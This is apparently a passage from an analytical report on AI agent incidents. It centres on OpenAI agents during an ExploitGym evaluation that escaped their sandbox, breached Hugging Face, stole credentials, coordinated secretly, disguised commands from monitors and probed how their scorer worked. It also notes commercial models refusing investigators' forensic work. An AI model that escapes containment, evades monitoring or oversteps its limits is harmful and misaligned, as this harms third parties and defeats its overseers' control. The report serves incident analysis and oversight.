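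Xiao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure their effect. They reported that when the agent had to work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Repairs also took about 30% longer. The 98% figure appears to leave out incidents that the agent failed to detect. These results support writing repair instructions in advance.

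To test the guardrails, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times. The first run had no guardrails, and each later run used those from the runs before:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The code agent ended with 9 guardrails and the simulated-home agent with 11, so on average each guardrail covered several tasks. The browser agent ended with 6, but it had only 8 incidents to learn from. Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how well the guardrails prevent new kinds of incident. The paper also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the accumulated guardrails would block.

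The developers wrote the incident rules from the test sets' descriptions of each risk, so they knew in advance what could go wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, using examples of the tasks, the detection rate ranged from 85% for code to 96% in the simulated home. Some of its rules were too narrow, and others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The payments company would have needed a rule about refunds without proof before it had any reason to expect such refunds.

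The other main limit is that AIR relies on the agent that caused the incident to detect and repair it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that both depend on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. That wouldn't help if the agent were confident but wrong. The refund agent had a note in its memory that late deliveries needed no proof. If it had checked its own payments against the refund policy, it would probably have read the same note and found nothing wrong. A separate check that reads the original policy and has no access to the agent's memory would be more likely to catch the mistake.

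## How have AI laboratories handled incidents caused by their own agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented because both companies reconstructed it from their own records and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

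### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report describes at least three earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal software service, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it.

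Much of the response on 5 July was sound. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's developer the next day. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. An agent had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

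The people leading that response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. The leaders treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. The repair probably worked as intended, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out.

OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, which differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have" and admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

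The advice on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because no customer was waiting for the test to finish. A day's delay would probably have done far less harm than an escape, so stopping the test made sense even if the chance of preventing an escape was small.

### From intrusion to shutdown

The times below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. They are measured from when the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production servers.

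| Event | When (UTC) | Time since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| Agents extract the first secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
| Last action Hugging Face could recover | 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
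| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's staff report all work with that family of models shut down | 23 July | 12 days |
| OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 29 July | 18 days |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and Dubach, summarising the company's timeline on his website, writes that it cut off access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which is sensible because the agents spread through its systems over a weekend.

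It is unclear how much these measures helped end the attack. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. But many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't determine, so the attack may already have been weakening.

Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't stop the agents, which OpenAI was still running. The agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. More than six days passed between the last recovered action at Hugging Face and OpenAI's first attempt to stop the test.

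In the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alarm and that attempt, agents stole more credentials, read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its challenge in the intended way.

Containment required more than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked new ExploitGym runs and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. The announcement on 23 July that all work with the model family had stopped was premature. OpenAI reports stopping all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and it found a remaining version four days later. To withdraw a model quickly, a company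 needs a complete list of where its copies are running.

### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again because its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files left by the agents. OpenAI wanted the credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

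Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If they had found it by 17 July, the two companies could have linked the break-in to OpenAI in their first conversation, two days before the agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. When a partner reports a break-in, a company that runs powerful agents should therefore ask whether the attacker took the company's data and whether any of the company's own systems appear in the partner's logs.

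During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers. The company says this reduced days of work to hours and kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident.

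### How do other incidents compare?

Disclosure took longer in three other incidents than the ten days it took OpenAI. The simplest comparison is the time from an agent's first reported action until the affected party or the public heard about it.

| Incident | Action | Report or confirmation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 to 10 days |
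| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | The public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's Gemini models | May | Confirmation in September | 3 to 5 months |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government on 10 September | 84 days |

Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the breaches after OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic also discovered them after that disclosure, it took at most nine days to make them public, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed. In that case, better monitoring would have reduced the delay far more than faster reporting. The 84-day Medicare interval could likewise reflect late discovery, slow reporting or both.

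The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, partly because OpenAI had help from a victim that had noticed the attack and published an account of it. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July concerned its internal systems and did not initially point to Hugging Face.

Second, the interval depends on which action it is measured from. On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI training run had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This did far less damage than the July intrusion, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the July attack 56 days after the May activity, and published the report that describes the May activity three months after it happened.

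### What did the companies pause?

None of the 2026 pauses was a full stop. They were closer to partial containment.

| OpenAI's measure | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions from 20 July | Runs of its most advanced models in research clusters, if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Customer products | A security review of each workload |
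| Two-week pause, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research and customer products | Stronger isolation, security tests and wider monitoring |
| Hold on its largest planned training run, until 28 August | That run | Smaller runs that tested the safeguards | More evidence that the models behave as intended |

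(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour.)

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, moving safety and alignment research first.

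eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the August pause as narrower than the word implies. But Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Both accounts can be true, since customers noticed nothing while a significant number of research workloads stayed off.

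The Hugging Face incident was also only part of the reason for the two-week pause. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened the rules again. The length of the pause therefore doesn't show how long OpenAI would have paused after the incident alone.

Safeguards add a continuing cost after work resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, though this varies considerably between workloads. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to reduce that cost once the incident is out of the news.

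Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 19 August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the second casts some doubt on Anthropic's earlier confidence.

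OpenAI's August conditions didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, had also announced a pause on all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. That account comes from the Press Trust of India, while the Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

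The September pause covered more work than the August one, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition includes no date and no test that an outsider could check. It would be easier to hold OpenAI accountable if the company had specified, for example, a set of simulated escapes that its monitors must catch before training restarts.

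### Which changes have outsiders checked?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They read messages and about 1,300 transcripts from the agents, relying heavily on AI tools that they warn were often unreliable.

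OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

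METR's investigation covered what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded or what it planned to change. The outside evidence is therefore much stronger for the attack than for the remedies:

| OpenAI's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account, and METR read the transcripts |
| It has helped to fix the weaknesses in the software service | JFrog, the software's developer, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the weaknesses and check the corrections |
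| Its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning | Outside METR's scope |
| Its research environments are better isolated | Outside METR's scope |

The security firm CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had retained it as an adviser, so it was less independent than METR.

OpenAI's monitor reads a model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI made it better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying this incident. Recognising this attack again would therefore be little evidence that the monitor can recognise a different one. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR also found that an agent had disguised the command it was running. These cases were small in scale, but a monitor that relies on the recorded command could miss them.

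OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. Its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33 if somebody had received it immediately. That pause might have prevented the theft of credentials at 14:43 and everything after it.

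The rule might have made no difference on 27 June. The on-call staff knew the activity was real, but it came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, so they could easily have classified it as a false alarm. OpenAI is writing criteria for such cases, including attempts by agents to cross boundaries or to coordinate without permission, and is deciding who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It also wants software that ends a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

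OpenAI built a test based on the incident to check its newer models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A few days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

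A model that passes all 300 runs of a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The July evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. At that rate, 200 out of 20,000 agents would act outside their limits, and the July incident showed how one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others.

### Disagreements about motive and responsibility

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answer they needed but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

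The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. Giving the agents an acceptable way to stop might have removed their reason for continuing, which hiding the solutions better would not have done. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. It could also review tasks that no model has solved before assigning them to thousands of persistent agents.

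Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread out of its author's control and led to his conviction. The comparison is only partly convincing. Morris deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent. Ignoring warnings looks more like negligence or recklessness, and the missed signals in May and June would matter more in a case based on either.

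Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

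### How much can four incidents show?

These cases show that agents can leave a test environment and reach other organisations' systems without anyone directing them to, and that a well-resourced laboratory can miss this for more than a week despite several warnings.

Like the entries in an incident database, these incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents cause such problems, and they are only a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

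The average delay in the table is probably too short as well, because the sample favours incidents that were discovered quickly. An incident from June that a company discovers next year can't appear in a comparison made in 2026. Ranking the companies by their delays would be equally unreliable, because a laboratory that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more old incidents and look worse than one that never searched.
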